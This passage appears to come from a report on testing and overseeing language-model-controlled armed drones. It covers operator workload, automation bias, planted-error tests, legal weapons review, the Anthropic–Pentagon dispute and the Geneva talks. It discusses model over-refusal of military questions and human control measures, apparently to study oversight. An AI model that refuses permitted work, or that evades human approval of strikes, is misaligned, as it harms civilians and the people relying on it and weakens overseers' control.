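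Refusal is also a poor way to settle doubtful cases, because the model has only part of the information. Its data may not show that the launcher is about to fire on a town, or that a hospital stands behind the trees. It seems better to use locks outside the model to block what is clearly forbidden, such as an attack without approval. When the model detects a sign of unlawfulness, the software should pause the attack, show the operator what the model detected and refer the question to a person with the authority to decide. The model should answer all other requests, including questions about who is near the target.

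To test whether a system can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, a legal adviser can write pairs of orders that differ in one fact. For example, the crew is loading a rocket in one version and has its hands up in the other. The tester then reports the share of lawful orders that the system wrongly blocked and the share of unlawful orders it carried out. In some tests, the crew should surrender partway through, which makes a lawful attack unlawful.

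Models trained for military use can behave very differently from one another. EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter military model refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost the same share as the public model it was built on, while another of the company's military models refused 33.8%. An armed force can find out how its own model behaves only by testing the installed version.

Companies can also refuse some military uses of their models. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Anthropic would not license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could be sure the weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers, and its relationship with the Pentagon broke down. Shoker and Dorsey consider such limits a low bar because they don't cover the tools that already help people select targets. A licence condition also doesn't enable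 the software to tell an unlawful order from a lawful one.

### How much a clean record proves

A vendor may report that its system made no unlawful strikes in 300 trials. The $3/n$ rule for orders without a mistake also applies here, so a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If the trials are independent, a system that strikes unlawfully in 1% of trials on average would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 300 ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$).

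Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. At that pace, an error rate of 1% would mean about 130 unlawful strikes in 38 days. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative AI is far too inaccurate for targeting and often only about 50% accurate. The best model in *WARBENCH* reached 92%, so the 50% figure cannot describe every task. But an 8% failure rate is still 800 times as high as one in 10,000.

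A test can also provide less evidence than its number of trials suggests. If civilians were near the target in only 30 of the 300 trials, the system could not have harmed any in the other 270. The clean record then rules out only harm rates above about 10% for attacks with civilians nearby. Repeating a scene creates a similar problem. If a vendor runs ten scenes 30 times each and the system does nearly the same thing every time a scene is repeated, the test amounts to little more than ten trials. Even with no failures in those ten scenes, the system could still fail in about a quarter of all scenes. The 32 trials in Minab likewise cover only one school, so their results don't describe schools in general.

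Testers learn more from each trial when the scenario is designed to put civilians in danger. If civilians are near the target in one real attack in 20, and the system fails in at most 1% of those cases, its overall rate of such failures is at most 0.05%, or five in 10,000 attacks. The one-in-20 figure is the weak point of this estimate because the enemy can raise it, for example by parking launchers beside schools.

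People make such mistakes too, and supporters of AI targeting argue that better information and more precise strikes protect civilians. Shoker and Dorsey find the public evidence for this claim poor and contested. A fair comparison would give human crews the same scenes, time and camera images, and count their unlawful choices the same way. If crews made unlawful choices in 3% of scenes and the system in 1%, that would be a serious argument for using the system in similar conditions.

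After a single unlawful strike, the tester needs about 475 trials in total, not 300, to rule out a rate above 1%. Developers will usually want to correct the fault and continue, but the corrected version is a different system, so the earlier clean trials don't count towards its total. The same applies to routine updates. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, compliance with requests to mark targets in satellite images rose from 6% to 92%, so a test officer who had approved the older model would have known almost nothing about how the newer one would behave.

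## Placing the human decision and testing it

Since no test can rule out every wrong strike, designers usually rely on a person to catch the ones that software misses. In the launcher hunt, the commander requires an operator to review and approve every proposed strike. Whether this review protects a farmer beside the launcher depends on when the operator decides, what the screen shows and how many other requests are waiting.

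### Four places for a decision

One person cannot fly 12 drones by hand. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for supervising teams of aircraft, notes that US civil rules let one person control only one small drone at a time without a waiver, and treats this as a sign of how much attention direct control takes. In its design, people set the mission's aim and limits, deal with exceptions and authorise actions, while the drones handle movement and coordination. A person can still decide at four points.

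| Point of decision | What the person has to know | Usual time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission | The aim, the area, the law, and how the drones behave when something unexpected happens | Hours or days | Nobody has seen the target yet |
| Approving a plan | Which drone goes where, and what the plan assumes or leaves out | Minutes | The situation can change after the approval |
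| Approving each engagement | What the target is, who is near it and how old the picture is | Seconds to minutes | Requests pile up |
| Watching, with power to stop | The same for every attack in progress, and how long a stop is still possible | Seconds | An attack that nobody notices goes ahead |

The last two points require nearly the same information but have opposite defaults. Suppose a radio call distracts the operator for 40 seconds. If each strike needs approval, the strike drone waits, and the launcher may escape. If the operator can only stop attacks, a drone with 30 seconds of flight left hits whatever it is heading for.

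Watching also quickly becomes harder as the number of attacks grows. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to notice a tractor near the target and ten more to decide, and the stop command takes two seconds to arrive. In a 30-second attack, that leaves eight seconds. If two drones attack at once and the operator deals with them in turn, the second stop command arrives after 42 seconds, which is too late.

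Approving a plan gives people more time, and designers can split the approval into stages. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, the operator can correct the software's labels for objects in the scene, then its breakdown of the task, and finally the assignment of drones. Correcting a mislabelled barn at the first stage keeps the mistake out of the plan. Ji and colleagues' rescue system shows a short summary, the code it will run and, on request, the model's reasoning. But no plan can show a tractor that arrives ten minutes later, so the launcher hunt needs a second human decision just before the strike.

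### How many drones one operator can serve

Sautenkov and colleagues cite a long-standing finding about supervising robots: the number one person can handle depends on how long a robot can go without attention, compared with how long it takes to deal with it. For approvals, this gives a simple formula for the workload:

$$L = \frac{N \times s}{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of drones, $s$ is the time one review takes, and $T$ is the time between two requests from the same drone. If each of 30 drones sends a request every ten minutes and each review takes 60 seconds, the load is $30 \times 1 / 10 = 3$, which would keep three operators busy without a pause. A single operator could serve ten drones, or all 30 if each review took 20 seconds. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a vehicle, but probably not to look at it from a second camera.

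A load of 1 leaves no slack, and requests do not arrive neatly one after another. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly $s$, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

$$W = \frac{L}{2(1-L)} \times s$$

With 60-second reviews, a request waits about 30 seconds on average when the operator has five drones ($L = 0.5$) and two minutes with eight. Adding a ninth drone roughly doubles the wait, to four and a half minutes. The formula slightly overestimates these waits, because a drone with a request in the queue does not send another.

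Real requests also come in bursts. If four drones see the same convoy and each sends a request, the last request waits three minutes for its review to begin. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 1.8 kilometres in that time. A test officer should therefore work out the load for the busiest five minutes of a mission as well as for the whole mission.

### One commander and about 100 vehicles

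Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. In November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a mixture of flying and ground vehicles. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and software estimated overall workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, exceeded the overload threshold.

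The commanders managed this by directing the vehicles through "plays" instead of steering them. Adams explains in Oregon State University's account that a commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback. If the play is to survey a building, the software picks suitable vehicles nearby. The work became much harder when this arrangement failed. In one early shift, the software assigned both real and simulated vehicles, so one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another point, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team kept issuing orders.

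Some periods were much worse than the 3% average. On the day when important visitors watched, 70 of the estimates from the first 35 minutes, about one in six, showed overload. Later in the same shift, one overload lasted more than three and a half minutes. A strike request that arrived during that time would probably not have been reviewed carefully.

There are several reasons not to apply this result directly to armed drones. The study had only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and they may not all have been active at once. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Both commanders also said that talking to teammates added to their workload, which the formula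 above leaves out.

The most important difference is in how targets were identified. In OFFSET, printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the vehicles looked up each tag's meaning in a table, so the commander never had to tell enemies from civilians. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less certain recognition could raise the workload, and report that live video had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. The study is good evidence that one trained person can give tasks to about 100 vehicles, but it does not establish that one person can judge their attacks.

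### Faster plans still need checking

Software that produces plans faster also creates more work for whoever has to check them. In the second of the US Air Force's 2025 DASH trials, teams built tools that match weapons to targets, and the organisers compared crews with and without the tools, according to the Department of War. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff working by hand produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute.

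However, some of the machines' plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. If a careful check takes one minute per plan, whether staff or machines wrote it, the machines' speed advantage shrinks from 400-fold to about sixfold. That is still a large gain, but checking would take up nearly all the time spent on each machine-written plan.

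The third trial produced more impressive figures. The Air Force's own report, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the best tool's share of viable plans as 97%, compared with 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the group behind the trials, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing data so that its software could process them. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

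The trial compared people's plans with machines' plans, so it did not measure how many of the 3% of bad plans a person would catch. Bad plans might be harder to catch with a good tool than with a poor one, because the reviewer sees about 32 sound plans for every bad one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools after seeing that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". That is a sensible reason to trust a first draft that someone will finish by hand, but not a strike request that needs only a click.

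Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and an offline language-model system the same ten questions from a manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets. Three analysts answered every question correctly, while the fourth and the system each got eight right. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, but 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, when it also wrote the justifications a person would need to check its answers. The researchers have designed a test in which analysts work with the system but have not yet run it.

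In the other test, three fighter pilots rated a system's answers about tactics. On a question about the weaknesses of a formation, every pilot gave all three models' answers only three points out of five. Dantas suspects that the search had supplied the models with poor passages. Experienced pilots can evidently recognise a thin answer, but the test included no deliberately wrong answers for them to catch.

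### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how strong this bias is when lives seem to be at stake. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed in half of the 12 rounds whether or not the participant was right.

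| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed in the second experiment, participants did worse than chance. A plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box still changed 65.1% of answers, so the effect did not depend on the robot being charming. Participants who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement contained no information.

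The participants were not simply careless. They had seen pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike, and most were unsure of their answers. Those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Accepting advice from a more capable partner is reasonable, but they had no evidence that the robot was one. It had told them it could make mistakes, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. The number of disagreements could hardly have warned them either, because a partner that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, which is hard to tell from six.

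The task tested memory rather than the reading of real drone footage, and the participants had no military training. A professional crew might do better, although it would also face fatigue and real danger. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Both ideas are worthwhile, but the participants had already given their own answer before the robot spoke, and this was not enough to protect them from its influence.

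*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found much more scepticism. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one participant wrote, and none of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. People's written reasons may differ from what they do, but the two studies also examined different things. People may distrust a machine's moral advice and still believe its description of a picture. That would be dangerous when people approve strikes, because a request such as "launcher, no civilians within 50 metres" looks like a plain statement of fact.

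The influence can also last after the advice stops. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same type of error without its help. An operator who has used the same recognition software for months may therefore have learned to make the same mistakes and be less able to catch them.

### An operator who approves everything

The standard of meaningful human control requires people to understand and steer the use of force well enough to answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven divide it into two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that its actions can be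 traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

An operator might approve all 40 strike requests in a shift, taking three seconds each on average. To test tracking, a reviewer can change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. If the reviewer adds a farmer to the picture and the operator still approves after three seconds, the approval does not depend on whether a farmer is there. The whole system might still meet the tracking condition if a separate program detects the farmer and blocks the strike, but the human approval would then add nothing to the farmer's protection.

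Tracing responsibility takes more than finding the operator's name in the log, because an operator who had no time to examine the target could hardly have understood what the strike would do. Responsibility may instead lie with the commander who assigned 30 drones to one operator, or with the designers who allowed three seconds for an answer. If they did not understand the consequences either, the log can be used to blame someone but not to show that anyone was in control.

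A quick approval can be sound, though. The operator may have watched the launcher for 20 minutes and needed the last three seconds only to confirm that nothing had changed. When an approval time is short, the reviewer should find out what the operator had seen beforehand.

The two conditions do not require anyone to press a button just before an attack. A ship's crew could meet them by setting a defensive gun to shoot down incoming missiles in an empty stretch of sea, understanding exactly what it will do, and answering for the result. Tracking can be hard to apply when people's reasons conflict, for example when the commander wants speed and the designer wanted caution. For a test, it seems best to use the commander's written order and the law of war, because both exist before the mission begins.

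### A pilot who confirms each launch

*Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) places the human decision at set points during a flight. In this design, from Beihang University and a Chengdu aircraft maker, a fighter pilot leads two drones and gives them orders in ordinary language. A language model matches each order to one of eight prepared routines, such as searching, flying in formation or launching a missile. Before launching a missile, a drone has to request the pilot's authorisation and wait for it.

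Two routines run without permission and interrupt whatever the drone is doing. One evades incoming missiles, and the other avoids friendly aircraft closer than 1,000 metres. This division is sensible because a drone that waited for permission to dodge a missile would often be lost, while a wrong launch could kill someone.

By default, a drone that finds a target and has no further orders moves on to its missile-launch routine. A pilot who only ordered a search may therefore find that the drone has turned towards the target, locked on and requested permission to fire. The pilot can still refuse, but only after the drone has prepared to attack.

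The language model also determines when each step of a routine has ended, and the step before the launch ends when the pilot has authorised the launch. Taken literally, this means the model determines whether the pilot has given permission. An ordinary program outside the model should check that instead, because a model could misread "not authorised yet" as permission.

The published test was a single scripted engagement in which the pilot and the two drones shot down two enemy fighters controlled by a fixed set of rules. The simulation paused whenever the pilot had to type something and ignored the language model's response time, so approval took no simulated time. At the speeds Shi and colleagues set, a drone and an enemy flying straight at each other close at about 630 metres per second. If the simulation had kept running, a ten-second approval would have used up about six of the 85 kilometres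 between the two sides when they launched.

### The argument from speed

Some people conclude from such figures that human approval has no future in air combat. Their argument has two stated premises and a conclusion.

1. Fights between drones are too fast for a person to approve each attack.
2. The side that waits for approval loses to the side that does not.
3. Armed forces must therefore give up approval.

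The first premise is true of only some decisions. Evading a missile takes seconds, but the launch in the Beihang scenario left time for a short approval, and a hunt for a rocket launcher can last an hour. Systems that consult a language model are often slow anyway, since the ones tested earlier took 12 to 19 seconds to plan. A mass attack leaves less time for each target. If 20 attack drones are one minute away, an operator has three seconds for each, but can make one decision for all of them by allowing the defences to shoot down any drone in a certain zone for the next two minutes. This works as long as no civilian aircraft or medical drone is likely to be in the zone, which somebody can check in advance.

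The experiments described here do not test the second premise. The DASH trials measured how fast people and machines made plans, not who would have won, and the Beihang simulation paused for the pilot. The harm from delay also depends on the mission. Waiting one minute for approval may do little harm if a camera drone keeps following the launcher, but many people could die if the launcher is about to fire on a town. The group in the example also has only four warheads, and a wrong strike made in haste would waste one even if it harmed nobody.

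Supporters could fairly answer that small delays add up over hundreds of fights, and that a country can't wait for perfect evidence while its rivals build faster systems. But testers can get the evidence easily by running the same simulated fights with approvals that take 0, 10, 30 and 60 seconds. If the win rate drops from 80% to 78%, the premise that human approval is too slow fails for that type of fight, but it holds if the rate drops to 40%.

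Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that nothing else can solve the problem and that losing is worse than the mistakes that approval would prevent. Its supporters rarely state this third premise. Armed forces can instead add operators, reduce the number of requests, approve narrow classes of target in advance, or keep such systems away from towns. Supporters' best reply is that trained operators are scarce and that no number of operators helps when jamming cuts the link. The drone then follows its lost-link rule, which a commander has to choose before the mission, when less information is available.

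The argument supports early decisions for defence against missiles and drones in places without civilian traffic. It does not justify removing approval for a strike beside a village, where there is usually more time and a mistake is far worse. It also gives designers a reason to be honest about very short approvals. If an operator has only three seconds to approve an attack, a reviewer should treat the attack as unapproved and demand limits strict enough for an attack without human approval.

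### Testing the operator with planted errors

A test officer can check whether an approval step works by inserting recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the operators catch. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. For armed drones, this should happen only in simulators or with disarmed weapons, because an undetected planted error would otherwise become a real strike.

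The errors should be ones the system could make. For example, a lorry loaded with pipes might appear as a launcher, or a real launcher might have a farmer beside it who is visible only from the second camera. The picture might be ten minutes old, or the coordinates might belong to the next farmyard. Before the test, an expert with unlimited time should look for each error on the screen the operators will use. If the expert can't find it, the screen lacks the necessary information. If the expert finds it but the operators don't, the likely causes are time pressure, training or automation bias.

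Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because operators who expect every second recommendation to be wrong will be unusually suspicious. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a test with 50 errors needs 1,000 recommendations, which ten operators could review in less than two hours at one per minute each. If they catch 45 of the 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since one inattentive operator could account for several of the misses.

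The share of errors caught is misleading by itself, because an operator who refuses every recommendation catches every error but makes the drones useless. The test officer also has to count the correct recommendations that operators refuse. If operators can only watch and stop attacks, a catch should count only if the stop command would have arrived in time.

Testers should also give the same scenes to operators without recommendations and to the software without operators, to see whether the combination is better than either one alone. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people alone were right 72% of the time and the robot, which answered at random, 50%. Together they were right about 63% of the time, so the robot made people less accurate.

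Finally, the officer should repeat the test with different numbers of drones, late in a shift, and again after the operators have used the system for several months. These invented results are for three hypothetical tests with 50 planted errors each, in which each drone sends one request every ten minutes.

| Drones per operator | Load with 60-second reviews | Errors caught | Correct recommendations refused | Typical review time |
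|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 46 of 50 | 6% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 0.6 | 42 of 50 | 5% | 44 seconds |
| 9 | 0.9 | 27 of 50 | 2% | 15 seconds |

With nine drones each, the operators still answered every request, but they did so by looking less closely. They also refused fewer correct recommendations than before, so a report on completed reviews would show no problem. If 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong, about one request in 310 would lead to a wrong strike with six drones per operator, and about one in 110 with nine. The commander should decide what rate is acceptable before the test, then use the results to set the maximum number of drones per operator.

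## Deciding whether the system may be used

Even if the 12 drones do well in tests, they could still be barred from use under several sets of rules, and a system can satisfy one set and break another. The commander's country may have to review the drones under the law on new weapons, and it probably has its own policy on autonomy. The company that supplied the language model may forbid some uses in its contract. Governments are also discussing international rules.

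### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when the state studies or develops the weapon. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon rules also require legal reviews of new weapons. No international body checks the results, and states seldom publish them.

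The lawyer usually asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects. A drone with an ordinary warhead should pass the first two tests easily. The language model complicates the third, because a drone that steers precisely can still hit a farmer whom the software has mistaken for a soldier.

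The orchestrator belongs in the review if its outputs affect which targets the drones attack, even if an armed force classifies it as planning software. Engineers can test this by changing one of its outputs in the replay described earlier and checking whether the drones then attack a different vehicle.

Updates are a harder problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the department handles them. A model stays the same once Anthropic has delivered it. To improve it, the company has to train a new model to replace it entirely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it, partly by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with people's.

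A lawyer can review one fixed version of the model, but that review is of little use in judging the next one. Other changes can also undermine the review, even if the model stays the same.

| Change | Why the old review may not cover it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or compressed model | Its mistakes may be completely different | All tests and the legal review |
| New wording in the standing prompt | Small changes in wording can change the plan | Tests of orders, limits and civilian harm |
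| New documents or maps for the model to look up | They affect the output like any other text in the prompt | Tests of the tasks that use them |
| Changes to the boundary program or weapon lock | The review relied on the old ones | All tests of limits |
| Move from a forest to a town | More civilians and different vehicles | Civilian tests and the legal review |
| More drones per operator | Approvals become less careful | Operator tests |

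Even a fixed model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the software processes the same scene 100 times and marks the launcher as the target 97 times and the ambulance beside it three times. If operators catch nine in ten of those mistakes, about three in 1,000 such scenes would still end in an attack on the ambulance. The law does not specify what error rate is acceptable.

A conditional approval seems best, and the words "in some or all circumstances" allow it. The lawyer might approve the 12 drones only for wooded areas without civilians nearby, with an operator approving every target and no more than six drones per operator. The approval should also name the model version and the error rate it relies on. If any of these changes, the approval lapses.

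### What national policy requires

In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and testers must try the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised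 defences against sudden mass attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and even the particular function, and that human judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. The inventory of decisions gives a reviewer something more definite to test.

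For the 12 drones, the lost-link setting can determine which rules apply. As long as an operator selects every target, the group is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. The directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact. If an engineer changes the default from "return" to "continue and search", the group becomes an autonomous weapon. The Swedish drone that chose its own target at Karlskoga would also count as an autonomous weapon, even with a pilot standing by.

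American policy became more permissive in 2026. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Neither step revises the directive, but a reviewer should check that the 2023 text is still in force before relying on it.

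Britain's policy is similarly flexible. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. British ministers have said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. What that promise rules out depends on the meaning of "fully", although it sounds stricter than the American directive. The directive gives a reviewer more to check because it specifies who must approve a weapon and when.

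In papers for the United Nations talks, China has described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning. A swarm with a working stop command would not fit this description, so a government could support a ban on "autonomous weapons" under this definition and give up almost nothing.

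### The supplier's terms and the Anthropic case

A supplier's contract may prohibit a use that the law and national policy permit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept all lawful uses. The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

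According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

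The government's main objection was to a private company limiting what elected leaders may lawfully order. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical objection, saying that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Having to phone a company while a launcher prepares to fire would be a serious problem for a commander. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

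However, the court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two restrictions, see the military's prompts, or shut down a model it had delivered. This gives less reason to fear that the company could switch off Claude during a battle. It also means that a reviewer cannot treat a supplier's ban as the same kind of safeguard as a weapon lock.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then did so under two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the second ruling.

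| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 |

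The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts about the technology. The California court stressed that a delivered model does not change. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old models forever. Both points are correct, since a delivered model is safe from later interference, but an armed force that wants better models still depends on its supplier.

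Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The California court had said that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The dispute was over whether it could also penalise the supplier it left. Neither ruling decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude could control one safely.

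On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

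OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published terms allow all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so relaxing them later would not loosen the limit. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause probably permits more than Anthropic's flat ban. In an internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater". He leads a competitor, and a reviewer would have to see the full contract and the software to judge the arrangements.

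For the 12 drones, the reviewer should compare the supplier's terms with the inventory of decisions. A strike that an operator approves may comply with both companies' terms, but a strike after the link is lost would probably break Anthropic's. The contract should also specify, before a mission, who decides in doubtful cases.

### What Geneva decided

International rules could eventually make some of these differences irrelevant. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

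Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the week. The account is detailed but critical in tone, as Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last morning, the plan was to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and an hour and a half later the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and the parties would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

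The change from "protocol" to "instrument" matters most, because a protocol to the convention is a treaty, while an instrument could be a voluntary code. The agreement also does not specify which weapons the rules would cover or how much human control they would require.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). France, Germany and Italy joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed committing to binding rules. The American government largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with the law of war.

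The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules urgently. Three days after the decision, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require human supervision.

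Under the ICRC's proposal, the village beside the woods would be a problem if a drone attacked the launcher by itself after losing contact, because such weapons would be allowed only where no civilians are present. If the software aimed at the crew instead of the launcher, the proposed ban on targeting people would also apply. The proposal would not cover strikes that an operator selects and approves.

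The Geneva agreement to hold two more years of talks changes nothing yet for the reviewer, since existing law already applies. Supporters can reasonably say that more talks are better than none. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners complained of another delay. Drones bought now could still be in service in 2028, so a purchase contract should let the buyer remove an autonomous mode without replacing the whole system.

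### The case for a ban

Most arguments for banning autonomous weapons combine a moral judgement with a claim about how the weapons behave. People still have to make the moral judgement after testing the claim against evidence.

| Argument | Premise | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Nobody may use a weapon without knowing well enough what it will hit | Moral judgement and existing law |
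| | People cannot know this well enough if software selects the target | Evidence |
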